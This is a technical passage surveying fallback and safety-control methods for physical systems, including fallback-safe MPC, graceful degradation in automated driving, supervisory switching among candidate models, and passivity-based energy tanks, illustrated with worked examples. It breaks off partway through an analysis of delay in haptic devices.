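The safety mode protects against a change in the safe set. *A robust model predictive control algorithm augmented with a reactive safety mode* (2013), the journal version, still assumes bounded disturbances. If a disturbance exceeds its bound, the state may leave the tube, and the safety mode may then start from a state outside the set in which it can keep the system.

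*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) applies a similar idea to the failure of a camera system. Its robots estimate part of their state with a neural network, which may give arbitrarily bad estimates in unfamiliar conditions. The fallback uses only measurements that stay accurate, such as speed. It must bring the robot into a recovery set, where the robot can stay safe without the neural network. For a drone whose vision system has failed, this set could be the states in which it has landed in a field.

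At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set for every disturbance in W. Both plans must begin with the same input, so if a monitor detects a vision failure one step later, the robot has already carried out the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. Fallback-Safe MPC kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a plan that would reach the far side. A simpler controller looked for a fallback only after the vision had failed, and had to land on the road.

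The guarantee requires the monitor to react no later than the first serious vision error. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor on recorded failures. If future failures come from the same distribution, the next one's warning score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of recorded scores. A threshold that would have missed few recorded failures will therefore probably catch the next one. The method needs at least 20 recorded failures to produce a useful monitor with at most a 5% chance of a miss. If conditions change after calibration, the guarantee weakens, and nobody can tightly bound how much without further assumptions.

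In a test of the method, a simulated aircraft taxied along a runway using a neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. After 100 calibration runs in varied weather, the aircraft made 900 test runs. With the permitted risk set at 10%, it never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where it braked to a stop, it would have failed without the fallback.

However, the normal and fallback plans use the same dynamics model and the same W. Rain that degrades the camera's images can also make the runway slippery, and if W does not allow for this, the aircraft may be unable to stop as planned.

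### The largest disturbance a state can tolerate

The engineer can also fix the state and find the largest W for which it is recoverable, rather than fixing W and finding the recoverable states. If W keeps its shape and only its size changes, each state has a single threshold size, because a state that is recoverable at one size is also recoverable at every smaller size.

The car at 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle stops in time if it decelerates at 3.33 m/s² or more. Its model predicts 7 m/s², so it can still stop if its actual deceleration is up to 3.67 m/s² below the prediction. Level 1 allows for a shortfall of up to 1 m/s² and level 2 for up to 5 m/s². The car can therefore stop in time under every shortfall that level 1 allows, but under level 2 only if the shortfall is 3.67 m/s² or less.

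*Robust Model Predictive Control with Adjustable Uncertainty Sets* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) makes the size and shape of the uncertainty set part of what an MPC controller optimises. The method can also find the largest constant set that a linear plant can tolerate indefinitely under a given feedback rule. *Anytime Primal–Dual Certification of the Maximum Disturbance Radius in Robust MPC* (Cai, Abdelghany and colleagues, 2026) calculates the "reserve", which is the tolerance that remains after a disturbance has exceeded the certified size.

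Distance from a constraint is a poor substitute for the reserve. Cai and colleagues found two states in a simple position-and-velocity model that were equally far from the position constraint but had reserves that differed by a factor of 35.8.

Finding the exact reserve requires solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solving it again after every large disturbance may take too long, so Cai and colleagues calculate lower and upper limits on the reserve. They repair the previous plan to fit the new state, and the disturbance size that the repaired plan can tolerate is the lower limit. The upper limit comes from the previous solution of the dual problem, a companion problem whose feasible solutions always give a value at least as large as the reserve. Further calculation makes the limits converge, and both remain valid if the controller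 has to stop calculating early.

In tests on a simulated car's steering, the limits never excluded the true reserve. With the longest planning period and a tolerance of 2%, the method was typically about five times as fast as solving the full problem again. With a shorter planning period it was typically twice as fast, but its slowest 5% of cases took at least 10.5 milliseconds, compared with at least 5.4 milliseconds for the slowest 5% when solving the full problem.

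The certificate applies to linear plants with a fixed feedback rule and assumes the plant's equations are still correct after the large disturbance. A single gust of wind fits that assumption better than a damaged wing. Even for a gust, the new reserve may be smaller than the disturbance that just occurred. The guarantee then holds only if every later disturbance is weaker than that one, and the engineer needs some reason to expect this.

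## Keeping part of the promise under weaker assumptions

Under the level 2 assumption, braking is not guaranteed to stop the car before the obstacle, but it still limits the speed of any impact. A larger uncertainty set means a controller can guarantee a given property from fewer states. Weakening the property increases the number of these states, so a weak enough property may still be achievable where the original is not.

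Graceful degradation combines the two changes. Engineers write an ordered list of assumption and guarantee pairs,

(A₁, G₁), (A₂, G₂), …, (Aₙ, Gₙ),

in which each assumption is weaker than the one before it, and so is each guarantee. For a car that has to pull over, A₁ might be that the other cars keep a constant speed, and G₁ that the car reaches the shoulder without a collision. A₂ might let the other cars brake and accelerate within limits, with G₂ promising only that the car does not collide.

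Herlihy and Wing (1991) gave an early formal version of this idea in *Specifying graceful degradation*, for programs that have to tolerate crashes and broken network links. They arranged the specifications in a lattice, which can branch, so what a program gives up can depend on which assumption fails.

### What makes a list sound

Each pair needs a controller, a set of entry states Pᵢ, and a proof that the controller secures Gᵢ from any state in Pᵢ as long as Aᵢ holds. Separate proofs are not enough, because each controller takes over in whatever state the previous one left the plant. The list as a whole also has to meet three conditions:

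- At the moment Aᵢ fails, the state is in Pᵢ₊₁.
- Nothing that happened before the switch has already violated Gᵢ₊₁.
- A monitor detects the failure of Aᵢ at once, or Pᵢ₊₁ includes a margin for the delay.

Even if G₁ implies G₂, as "reach the shoulder without a collision" implies "do not collide", a controller pursuing G₁ may be unable to keep G₂ once an assumption fails. For example, it may accelerate into a gap because it relies on the car ahead to keep its speed. If that car then brakes, the accelerating car may be too close to stop in time, although it has not yet hit anything.

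In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2014) require that a higher controller never take an action that the lower ones would not allow. They consider it too weak to require only that the higher goal imply the lower one, because controllers at different levels may pursue the same lower goal in different ways.

One example is a warehouse robot with three goals. The highest is to deliver complete orders, which assumes that every product is eventually in stock, that the storage slots work, and that the robot moves reliably. If stock runs out or slots jam, the robot delivers any order with at least one product available, and one working slot is enough for this. The lowest goal is to move supplied products into storage, which assumes only that the robot can travel reliably between the supply area and the slots. All three goals depend on this movement,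 so enough wheel slip could defeat them all.

Beneath these levels, D’Ippolito and colleagues add one more, with a model in which anything can happen and a goal that any behaviour satisfies.

### The logic of a layered Simplex

To apply graceful degradation to automated driving, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, place two backup controllers beneath an advanced controller. The upper backup has the stronger guarantee and needs the stronger assumption. They write each claim about these controllers in the form

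A : [P] α [Q] : G.

Here α is a control program, P is a condition on its starting state, and Q is a condition on its final state. If α starts with P true and the assumption A holds throughout, then α finishes with Q true and the guarantee G holds throughout. G also holds up to any given moment if A has held up to that moment, so a later failure of A does not cancel the guarantee for the time before it.

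The construct "α as long as A" runs α while A is true and halts it as soon as A becomes false, even halfway through a manoeuvre. An ordinary program loop would check A only between complete runs of α. Eberhart and colleagues use "as long as" to build a fallback, which runs α as long as a switching condition C holds and starts a second program, β, if C fails.

If the controller α guarantees G and keeps the condition C true whenever the original assumption A holds, then the fallback β never starts under A. Adding β therefore does not weaken the original guarantee.

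A weak rule covers the case in which only a weaker assumption A′ holds. It concludes that the combination secures a weaker guarantee G′, still starting from P. Its main premises are:

- Under A′, β secures G′ from any state that satisfies its own entry condition P′.
- A′ and C together imply A, so if A fails while A′ holds, C fails too and β starts.
- Some condition E is certain to hold at the moment of interruption, and E implies both P′ and G′.

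The last premise deals with the entry state. Suppose α keeps the gap to the car ahead larger than a safe distance d, and C fails just as the gap shrinks to d. Because the gap changes continuously, it is still at least d at that moment, so β has to be safe from a gap of exactly d. In this model the lane number jumps during a lane change, so C also requires a safe gap in the next lane before the car starts to move across.

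Control can also return to α, so the system could switch back and forth forever. Eberhart and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of switches or using timers. They also require a larger safety margin for returning to α than for staying with it.

### Pulling over when other cars change speed

In the main case study, a car has to cross a road with three other cars on it and stop at a chosen point on the shoulder. The upper backup controller plans the whole manoeuvre assuming that the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, the lower backup controller takes over and only avoids collisions.

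The lower controller uses responsibility-sensitive safety, a method that pairs a condition on the traffic with a response that is provably safe whenever the condition holds. For one car following another, the condition is that the gap exceeds

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at v and the front car at v_f. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b. The front car brakes at up to B.

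Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it responds. It then needs 55.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m.

Eberhart and colleagues tested the layered design in simulation, with a research prototype from Mazda as the advanced controller. They varied the stopping point, the initial positions and speeds, and whether and when other cars braked. No collisions occurred, and the car reached its stopping point in every setting where the other cars did not brake.

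In two runs the car reached the shoulder even though another car had broken the constant-speed assumption. Both began with the car at 14 m/s, the others at 10 m/s, and the upper backup accelerating to merge in front of a car in the next lane. The car ahead then braked at 3 m/s², so the lower backup took over and braked too. In one run the braking was brief, and the upper backup then resumed the original merge. In the other the braking lasted two seconds, which left no safe way to merge in front, so the upper backup slowed the car and merged behind. The weak guarantee does not cover reaching the shoulder. The car got there in both runs because the design returns control to the upper backup whenever that backup's conditions hold again.

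### What the weak guarantee still assumes

When the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s², it invalidates the constant-speed assumption. The collision-avoidance guarantee is a surviving claim, because it allows for harder braking than that. It still depends on several premises about the other cars:

- They stay between the legal minimum and maximum speeds. If the minimum is above zero, this excludes a car that has stopped in its lane.
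- The car in front brakes no harder than B.
- Any car behind keeps a safe distance of its own.

The weak guarantee's assumptions are not simply weaker than the strong guarantee's, because they add a premise about the cars behind. If the car in front brakes while a lorry follows too closely, neither guarantee applies. Eberhart and colleagues defend the premise by arguing that the automated car would not be responsible for being hit from behind, but that does not make the collision less likely.

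Both levels assume that the automated car responds within ρ, brakes at b, and measures gaps and speeds correctly. If its brakes deliver only 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the safe distance grows from about 40 m to 59 m, and a car that kept the original distance could hit the stopped car in front at 10.5 m/s. At level 2, with only 2 m/s² assured, the automated car would need about 96 m.

The layered design thus degrades gracefully when other drivers behave unexpectedly, but not when the automated car's own dynamics model fails. It has some margin even then, because b is a comfortable braking rate and a car in good condition can brake harder. If the car could brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance would be only 13 m.

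The weak guarantee also doesn't specify where the car stops. It may stop in a traffic lane, which matters for the legal rules on fallback states. The car stays with the upper backup only while the other cars' accelerations are exactly zero. Real drivers vary their speed all the time, so the strong guarantee would rarely apply for long. An intermediate pair that allowed small changes in speed could more often preserve the promise of reaching the shoulder, but it would need its own proof.

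### Controllers generated from a specification

The same problem arises in systems that move in discrete steps, such as the flight control example. A controller generated from a formula "assumptions → guarantees" may do anything once an assumption is false. Bloem and colleagues therefore want the controller to meet its guarantees as well as possible after a violation, and to keep trying even when it cannot succeed in the worst case. They also want it to help the environment satisfy the assumptions, or at least not to prevent the environment from doing so.

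A controller can satisfy its specification by making the assumptions fail. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a controller that must grant every request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the controller never grants anything, the two assumptions cannot both hold, so it satisfies the specification without granting a single request. Bloem and colleagues reviewed eleven approaches and found none that met all their goals.

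Some approaches keep the full guarantee but tolerate only a limited number of violations of the assumptions. *DCSYNTH* (2017) describes one version, k,b-resilience. A recovery period is a run of at least b steps in which the assumptions hold. A k,b-resilient controller meets its guarantees as long as no more than k violations occur between one recovery period and the next. With k = 2 and b = 3, it must cope with two violations, then three normal steps, then two more violations. If a third violation comes before the three normal steps, the guarantee lapses. To find the largest possible k, an engineer would have to repeat the calculation for different values, so *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) looks directly for controllers that withstand as many disturbances as possible.

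Other approaches weaken the guarantee in proportion to the violation of the assumptions. *Synthesizing robust systems* defines graceful degradation as a system error that grows slowly with the environment's error. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool for building systems that violate their safety guarantees only finitely many times if the environment violates the safety assumptions only finitely many times.

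Robust linear temporal logic, which Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced in 2016, can require a weaker guarantee when an assumption holds only in part. Temporal logic describes sequences of events with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The robust version ranks five outcomes for "always p", from best to worst: p holds at every step, at every step from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. An implication is fully true only if its guarantee ranks at least as high as its assumption. A single formula can therefore stand for a list of assumption and guarantee pairs.

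These weaker promises suit systems that can recover from a violation, such as a server that answers a request late. A promise of finitely many violations is of little use for a car, because one of those violations could be a collision.

### Learning a weaker specification

A program can rewrite the specification after a violation instead of preparing for violations in advance. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that this can weaken the specification more than necessary. Their example is an arbiter, a device that decides which of two components may use a shared data connection. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never serve both components at once, and grant nothing while it is locked. The original specification assumes that it is never locked.

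When a lock occurs, an earlier repair method deletes the assumption that the lock violates, along with the rule against granting access during a lock. Deleting the rule is unnecessary, because a controller can meet all the original guarantees if the specification instead assumes that the arbiter always becomes active again eventually. Georgescu and colleagues explain that the earlier method did not find this repair because it stopped at the first workable solution and considered too few kinds of change.

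The other example is a mine pump that has to run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because running it then could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, deleting the assumption forces the program to delete one of the two rules too. The resulting controller keeps the pump permanently on or permanently off. A smaller change would keep the methane rule and run the pump whenever the water is high and there is no methane. Logic alone cannot determine which rule matters more, so someone who understands the explosion risk has to choose.

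Georgescu and colleagues' program weakens individual formulas instead of deleting them. In five case studies, including the arbiter and the mine pump, it found a specification that preserved every original guarantee. But the mine pump's two rules require the pump to be both on and off when high water and methane occur together. A controller can satisfy both rules only if the revised assumption still excludes that combination whenever the controller follows its strategy. An engineer would have to check whether the real mine satisfies that assumption.

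When two repairs have the same guarantees, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the one with the stronger assumption, whereas earlier work usually preferred the weaker. A large relaxation based on one violation may not cover the next, and relaxing the assumption again may leave no controller that can meet the guarantees. This reasoning suits a system that can adapt after each surprise, but a car that is already braking may not get another chance to adapt, and the next observation can more easily refute a stronger assumption.

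The program is also too slow to use during operation, according to Georgescu and colleagues. For the mine pump, it examined more than 4,500 candidate specifications before selecting one. The researchers suggest estimating future violations and preparing specifications for them in advance, but the engineer would then again have a list of fallbacks that covers only the violations someone anticipated.

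## Switching among several candidate models

Stephen Morse developed supervisory control in the 1990s and extended it with João Hespanha and Daniel Liberzon. The engineer writes a model for each way the plant might behave and designs a controller for each model. A supervisor then uses incoming measurements to choose among the controllers. The models are treated as alternatives, whereas a list of prepared fallbacks usually runs from strong assumptions to weak ones, and control moves down the list as assumptions fail.

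As an example, let x be a cart's distance in metres from the middle of a track, and suppose that

x(k+1) = x(k) + bu(k),

where b is 1 if the motor's wires are the right way round and −1 if a technician has reversed them. The controller for b = 1 applies u = −x, and the controller for b = −1 applies u = x. Each brings the cart to the middle in one step if its model is correct. People may be standing more than a metre from the middle, so the safe set is |x| ≤ 1.

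### How the supervisor chooses

Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, in *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*, describe a supervisor that runs all the candidate models in parallel. Each model predicts the plant's output from the actual inputs and measurements, and the supervisor keeps a running score of its errors. A typical score for model p is

μ_p(t) = ε + ∫₀ᵗ exp(−2λ(t − s)) e_p(s)² ds,

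where e_p is the prediction error, λ determines how quickly old errors lose weight, and ε is a small positive constant. Without this loss of weight, a model that had been accurate for hours could keep the lowest score long after the plant had changed. The supervisor can score every model at every moment, including those whose controllers are idle.

If the supervisor always used the controller whose model had the lowest score, it could switch back and forth rapidly. Hysteresis prevents this by requiring a clear difference between the scores before a switch. With a hysteresis constant of 0.5, the supervisor switches only when the current model's score is at least 1.5 times the lowest score.

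Another option is a dwell time, a minimum wait between switches, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* also mentions for backup controllers. Rapid switching can destabilise a plant even if each controller would stabilise it alone, and the wait gives the disturbance from one switch time to die away. But the supervisor may have to keep a bad controller in place until the wait is over.

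*Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that a disturbance can also trigger an unwanted switch. Suppose the cart's wiring is correct and the cart is at 0.1 m. The controller applies u = −0.1, but a bump pushes the cart 0.15 m outwards, so it ends up at 0.15 m. The correct model predicted 0 m and the reversed model predicted 0.2 m, so the reversed model has the smaller error. If only the latest error counted, the supervisor would switch to the wrong controller, which would move the cart to 0.3 m. Counting errors over a longer period would make this mistake less likely but would also delay the response to a real fault.

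### The stability theorem

The proof that supervisory control works combines four properties:

1. At least one candidate model is close to the plant, so its prediction error stays small.
2. The switching rule keeps the error of the model in use within a fixed multiple of the smallest error.
3. Each controller stabilises its own model, so the state can become large only if that model's prediction error does too.
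4. Switching does not destroy this link between the error and the state.

Together these imply that the state stays bounded. A wrong model can remain in use if it predicts well under the controller designed for it, so the supervisor need not find the correct one.

Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, prove a stability result for linear plants with one input and one output. They assume that some candidate controller stabilises each nominal model, and that noise and disturbances are bounded, though the engineer need not know the bounds. For any limit on the size of the initial state, there is a tolerance δ* > 0 such that all signals stay bounded if the plant differs from one of the nominal models by less than δ*. If one model matches the plant exactly and there is no noise, switching stops after a finite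 time and the output converges to zero.

The tolerance is necessary because the effects of unmodelled dynamics grow with the input. A large state leads to large inputs, which increase the prediction error, which can make the state larger. If the model is close enough to the plant, this cycle dies out. The theorem shows that a suitable δ* exists, but the engineer still needs a reason to believe that the plant is that close to one of the models. *Robust Stability for Multiple Model Adaptive Control*, by Buchstaller and French, gives robust stability and performance bounds for a wide class of such algorithms.

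### Scoring controllers without a plant model

*The unfalsified control concept and learning* (Safonov and Tsao, 1997) proposed testing controllers directly against recorded data. A controller is falsified if the data show that it could not have met its performance requirement. The test can rule out a controller before it is connected to the plant.

To see how this works, let each of the cart's controllers accept a target position r. The controller for b = 1 becomes u = r − x, and the one for b = −1 becomes u = x − r. Suppose the cart was at 0.6, received an input of −0.6, and moved to 1.2. For each controller, the test finds the target that would have made it produce that input:

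- For u = r − x, the target would have been 0. The cart missed it by 1.2 m, which falsifies the controller if the requirement allows a smaller miss.
- For u = x − r, the target would have been 1.2. The cart reached it exactly, so this controller remains unfalsified.

The calculation does not use b or any other model of the cart. But past steps guarantee nothing about the next one without some assumption about the plant. In *Stability of Unfalsified Adaptive Control Using Multiple Controllers*, Wang and Safonov prove stability whenever the finite set of candidates contains a stabilising controller. This condition is weaker than assuming that one of several models is accurate, but it is still an assumption about how the plant responds to inputs.

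### Stability is weaker than safety

If the wires are reversed and the supervisor starts with the controller for b = 1, each step doubles the cart's distance from the middle. From 0.6, the cart moves to 1.2, where it may hit someone. The reversed model predicted this position exactly, so the supervisor switches controllers and brings the cart back to the middle on the next step. The system is stable, because the cart's position stays bounded and converges to zero, but the cart left the safe set when it moved to 1.2.

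With a dwell time of three steps, the cart would go from 0.6 to 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 before the supervisor could switch. The path is still bounded and ends at zero, but the stability theorem sets no advance limit on how far the state may go before it returns.

In one of Hespanha and colleagues' simulations, a supervisor controlled an electric motor whose load and internal resistance changed suddenly. It estimated the new values correctly and kept the motor close to the desired speed, apart from brief bursts of error when the changes occurred. Many motors could tolerate such a burst, but it might make a car hit a nearby obstacle. Unfalsified control has the same weakness. In *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon urge caution because the algorithm can temporarily connect a destabilising controller.

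The cart's collision was avoidable. At 0.6, any input of size 0.4 or less keeps the cart in the safe set for both values of b. An input of −0.3, for example, moves it to 0.3 if the wiring is correct and to 0.9 if it is reversed. Either result reveals b, and the matching controller can then bring the cart to the middle. The original supervisor failed because it acted as if its preferred model were true, which control engineers call certainty equivalence.

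Disturbances make this test harder. If a disturbance can move the cart by up to 0.05 m at each step, only an input larger than 0.05 is sure to reveal the sign of b. The input must also be small enough that the cart stays safe if it moves in the wrong direction and the disturbance pushes it further. From 0.6, inputs of size between 0.05 and 0.35 meet both conditions. From 0.95, no input does, although the cart could return safely from there if the supervisor already knew b.

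In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review methods that apply this principle to driving. They call a planner proactive if it prepares a branch for each possible development, such as another car cutting in or staying in its lane. The branches share the same inputs until the vehicle can tell which development is occurring, as in Fallback-Safe MPC. A reactive planner applies the corresponding response only after it has identified the development, which may be too late.

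### Bounds on learning which controller works

In *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, Sun and Jadbabaie (2026) calculate how long it takes to find the right controller among N candidates. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn, while playing several slot machines, which one pays best.

One algorithm uses a controller for a fixed number of steps and then scores it. To test for instability, the algorithm estimates the state at the start of the trial, predicts the final output, and compares it with the measurement. For the other part of the score, it adds small random inputs and checks whether the plant's response matches the controller's model. It next tries the controller with the best average score plus a bonus, which is larger for controllers it has tried less often.

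With high probability, it finds the matching controller in a number of steps proportional to N(log N)². Sun and Jadbabaie's earlier method, from *A least-square method for non-asymptotic identification in linear switching control* (2024), needed a number proportional to N². The new result assumes that the true plant is one of the candidates and that the candidates' responses differ enough under each controller.

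The algorithm also limits the sum of the squared state sizes in proportion to the disturbances and random inputs, but the factor for the search period grows exponentially with roughly N log N. Such factors grow so quickly because errors compound while the wrong controller is in use. Ten consecutive steps with the wrong controller multiply the cart's distance from the middle by 1,024. Sun and Jadbabaie expect the worst case to be very rare in practice, but they cite earlier work showing that some exponential penalty is unavoidable when an algorithm has to test unstable controllers.

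In a simulation with 21 candidates, the method produced a smaller initial swing than a conventional supervisor, mainly because it abandoned a controller as soon as that controller failed the instability test. It also kept trying other controllers later, whereas the conventional supervisor stopped switching once it had found a suitable one. Trying more controllers gives better evidence about which is best, but near the edge of a safe set even one trial of a bad controller can cause an accident. The method's guarantee does not include a constraint such as |x| ≤ 1, and it assumes Gaussian disturbances, which have no maximum size.

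### Overlap between invariant sets

Even if the supervisor identifies a change in the plant at once, the new controller can keep the plant safe only if the state at the time of the switch is in that controller's invariant set. Zheng and colleagues note that a state with a valid safety certificate in one mode may lack one immediately after a switch, before the state has changed.

Take the unstable plant from the Simplex example, with a = 1 and a steady wind c:

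ẋ = x + u + c, with |u| ≤ 1 and safe set |x| ≤ 2.

If the wind is c = 0.5, the controller can keep the plant in the safe set from any state between −1.5 and 0.5. If c = −0.5, it can do so from any state between −0.5 and 1.5. At x = 1.2, the plant is therefore recoverable when c = −0.5 but not when c = 0.5. If the wind reverses to c = 0.5 there, the plant leaves the safe set after about 0.8 seconds, even under full correction.

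Because the wind may reverse at any moment, the controller must keep x in the overlap, between −0.5 and 0.5. This is the same recoverable set as under arbitrary disturbances of up to 0.5, so in this example knowing the current wind does not enlarge the region in which the plant can safely operate. If the supervisor needs time to detect the reversal, the plant must stay further inside the overlap.

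For a wind of 1.2, the recoverable set runs from −2 to −0.2 in one wind direction and from 0.2 to 2 in the other. The two sets do not overlap, so no controller could guarantee safety through an unannounced reversal. If a forecast gave enough warning, the controller could let the wind carry the plant towards the other set before the reversal, but it would also need a guarantee of safety during the crossing.

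### How many candidates are enough?

*Multiple Model Adaptive Control, Part 1* (Anderson, Brinsmead and colleagues, 2000) shows that a finite set of controllers can often control infinitely many possible plants. A controller designed for one plant usually works for similar plants too. If the unknown parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, the plant varies continuously with them, and every plant in the set has a satisfactory controller, then finitely many of these controllers are enough. The measure of similarity has to reflect how the plants behave under feedback, because two plants with similar parameters can require very different controllers.

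For the cart, the controller u = −x/p multiplies the distance from the middle by 1 − b/p at each step. The distance at least halves when b is between 0.5p and 1.5p, so four controllers, with p = 2, 6, 18 and 54, cover every b from 1 to 40. If each step must shrink the distance to a tenth or less, each controller covers only 0.9p to 1.1p, and the same range needs 19 controllers. A plant with two such unknown parameters could need 19² = 361.

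Anderson and colleagues studied a more complicated plant whose gain, the strength of its response, could also lie anywhere from 1 to 40. A set of 21 models, each with a gain 1.2 times the previous one, had been found by trial and error, and they confirmed by calculation that this was a good choice. They also found that, under some common descriptions of model error, a finite set of models cannot cover every possible plant unless the engineer adds physically realistic restrictions on the plant.

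A denser set of candidate models leaves fewer gaps but makes neighbouring models harder to distinguish. This matters less for an ordinary supervisor if either neighbour's controller works, but Sun and Jadbabaie's algorithm has to find the exact match, so the required length of each trial grows with the inverse square of the smallest difference between the candidates' responses. Adding models between the existing ones also does not help if the plant is outside the range the engineer considered.

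### When every candidate fails

Suppose someone fits the cart with a stronger motor, so that b = 3. Neither controller then stabilises the cart, because the one for b = 1 multiplies x by −2 at each step and the one for b = −1 multiplies it by 4.

If b is actually 3 and the cart starts at 0.1 with the controller for b = 1, it moves to −0.2, 0.4, −0.8 and then 1.6. At every step, the model with b = 1 has half the prediction error of the model with b = −1, so a supervisor that only compares scores will never switch, even though both models are wrong. The careful test for reversed wiring may also fail. From 0.6, an input of 0.3 was safe for both candidates, but with b = 3 it sends the cart to 1.5.

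The supervisor therefore also needs an absolute test of whether any candidate is consistent with the data. If disturbances are at most 0.05, the first move from 0.1 to −0.2 rules out both models, because their prediction errors are 0.2 and 0.4. The supervisor can detect this while the cart is well inside the safe set, but it then has no model to justify its next input, which is the same problem it faced when the original model failed.

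The engineer could raise the disturbance bound to 0.2, which would make b = 1 consistent with the data again. The next move, from −0.2 to 0.4, would then contradict b = 1 with an error of 0.4. Errors that grow in proportion to the input suggest that b is wrong, and a larger disturbance bound would hide this.

A better response is to keep the parts of the model that are still consistent with the data. If the equation x(k+1) = x(k) + bu(k) and the original disturbance bound are still correct, the first move implies that b lies between 2.5 and 3.5. For every b in that range, the controller u = −x/3 reduces the cart's distance from the middle to at most a sixth of its previous value at each step, plus up to 0.05 m from the disturbance. The supervisor can therefore use this controller while gathering data for a better model.

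This repair was easy because the equation had only one unknown number and the cart was near the middle when the candidates failed. A faulty position sensor or a delay in the motor could also have falsified both models, and the range for b would then be meaningless. Zheng and colleagues describe the contingencies in their review as "known unknowns", because designers know their form in advance but not when they will occur. The guarantees cover only the branches the designers modelled. For anything else, the system needs a fallback that does not depend on any candidate being right, such as one based on the greatest distance the motor could move the cart in one step.

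## Fallbacks based on energy, actuator limits and rates of change

When every candidate model has failed, an engineer may still know that a damper takes energy out of whatever it slows, that a motor has a maximum force, and that the plant usually responds to its inputs in much the same way at neighbouring states. Each of these facts can support a fallback that needs far less knowledge than a full dynamics model, but some of these fallbacks guarantee something other than safety.

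### Passivity and the unknown mass

A system is passive if its stored energy never rises by more than the energy that its surroundings supply. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, write this condition as

V(x(t)) − V(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ y(s)'u(s) ds,

for every input u and every time t. V is the stored energy, which cannot be negative, and y is an output whose product with u is a power. If u is a force, for example, y is a velocity.

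Suppose a trolley of unknown mass m is rolling across a level floor at speed v, and the fallback applies the force −dv, where the engineer chooses the positive number d. The trolley then follows mv̇ = −dv, and its kinetic energy ½mv² changes at the rate

mvv̇ = −dv².

This is never positive, whatever the mass, so the trolley cannot speed up. Its speed decays as v₀e^(−dt/m), and it travels a total distance of mv₀/d. With d = 50 newtons per metre per second and a starting speed of 1 m/s, a 10 kg trolley rolls 0.2 m and a 100 kg trolley rolls 2 m. If there is a wall 1 m ahead, the heavier trolley hits it at 0.5 m/s.

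If observations refute the engineer's belief that the mass was 10 kg, the energy claim is still justified but the 0.2 m claim is not, because any limit on the distance requires an upper limit on the mass.

The energy claim assumes that the speed sensor has the right sign, the actuator pushes against the motion, and the floor is level. If the motor's wires are reversed, the force becomes +dv and the trolley accelerates. On a 5% slope, the 100 kg trolley would start from rest and approach about 1 m/s, because gravity supplies energy that the calculation left out.

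Passivity is most useful for robots that touch things nobody has modelled. Califano and colleagues explain that a passive robot forms a stable system with any passive environment, whereas any non-passive robot would be unstable in some passive environment. Many roboticists therefore treat passivity as a requirement. Califano and colleagues doubt that it suits every task, since a walking robot, for example, has to keep adding energy.

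### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a counter in the controller's software that limits the energy the controller can add to the plant to a fixed budget. When the controller does work on the plant, the software subtracts that work from the counter, and when the plant does work on the controller, the software adds it back. The sum of the plant's energy and the counter can then rise only if something outside supplies energy. If the counter falls to a small minimum, the software sets the controller's force to zero until energy flows back.

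Califano and colleagues analyse a constant force F that pushes a mass m from rest. An energy tank holding T₀ joules runs out after √(2mT₀)/F seconds. With 1 J and a force of 1 N, a 1 kg mass empties the tank in 1.4 seconds and reaches 1.4 m/s, while a 0.1 kg mass empties it in 0.45 seconds and reaches 4.5 m/s. The tank limits the energy even if the mass is unknown, but the top speed depends on the mass. After the tank empties, the mass keeps coasting at the speed it has reached.

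The energy counter has to match the work actually done. If a faulty motor delivers twice the commanded force, the software will count only half the energy.

Since a tank works with any controller, researchers have combined it with learned ones. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, train a robot arm to push boxes and slide a tool through a maze. Their safety layer multiplies each command by

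γ = min(1, P_max/p, E/(pΔt)),

where p is the power that the command would exchange with the surroundings, P_max is the power limit, E is the energy left in the tank and Δt is the length of a control step. If the limit is 5 W and a command would exchange 20 W, the layer cuts the command to a quarter. This tank never refills, and it counts energy flowing in either direction as spending, so a long task can exhaust it even when the robot has added little energy overall.

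### What breaks passivity

The trolley's energy claim holds for any mass only if the force follows the speed continuously. A digital controller reads the speed once every T seconds and holds the force constant until the next reading. Over one period, the speed changes from v to

(1 − dT/m)v.

If dT/m is greater than 2, the trolley reverses at every step and moves faster each time. With d = 50 and T = 0.01 seconds, this happens to any trolley lighter than 0.25 kg. The energy claim therefore holds for the digital version only if the mass is above a lower limit.

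Delay causes the same problem. Imagine a hand-held device that simulates a wall by pushing back like a spring of stiffness K. Because the software holds each force for a period T, the force is on average half a period out of date:

−Kx(t − T/2) ≈ −Kx(t) + (KT/2)v(t).
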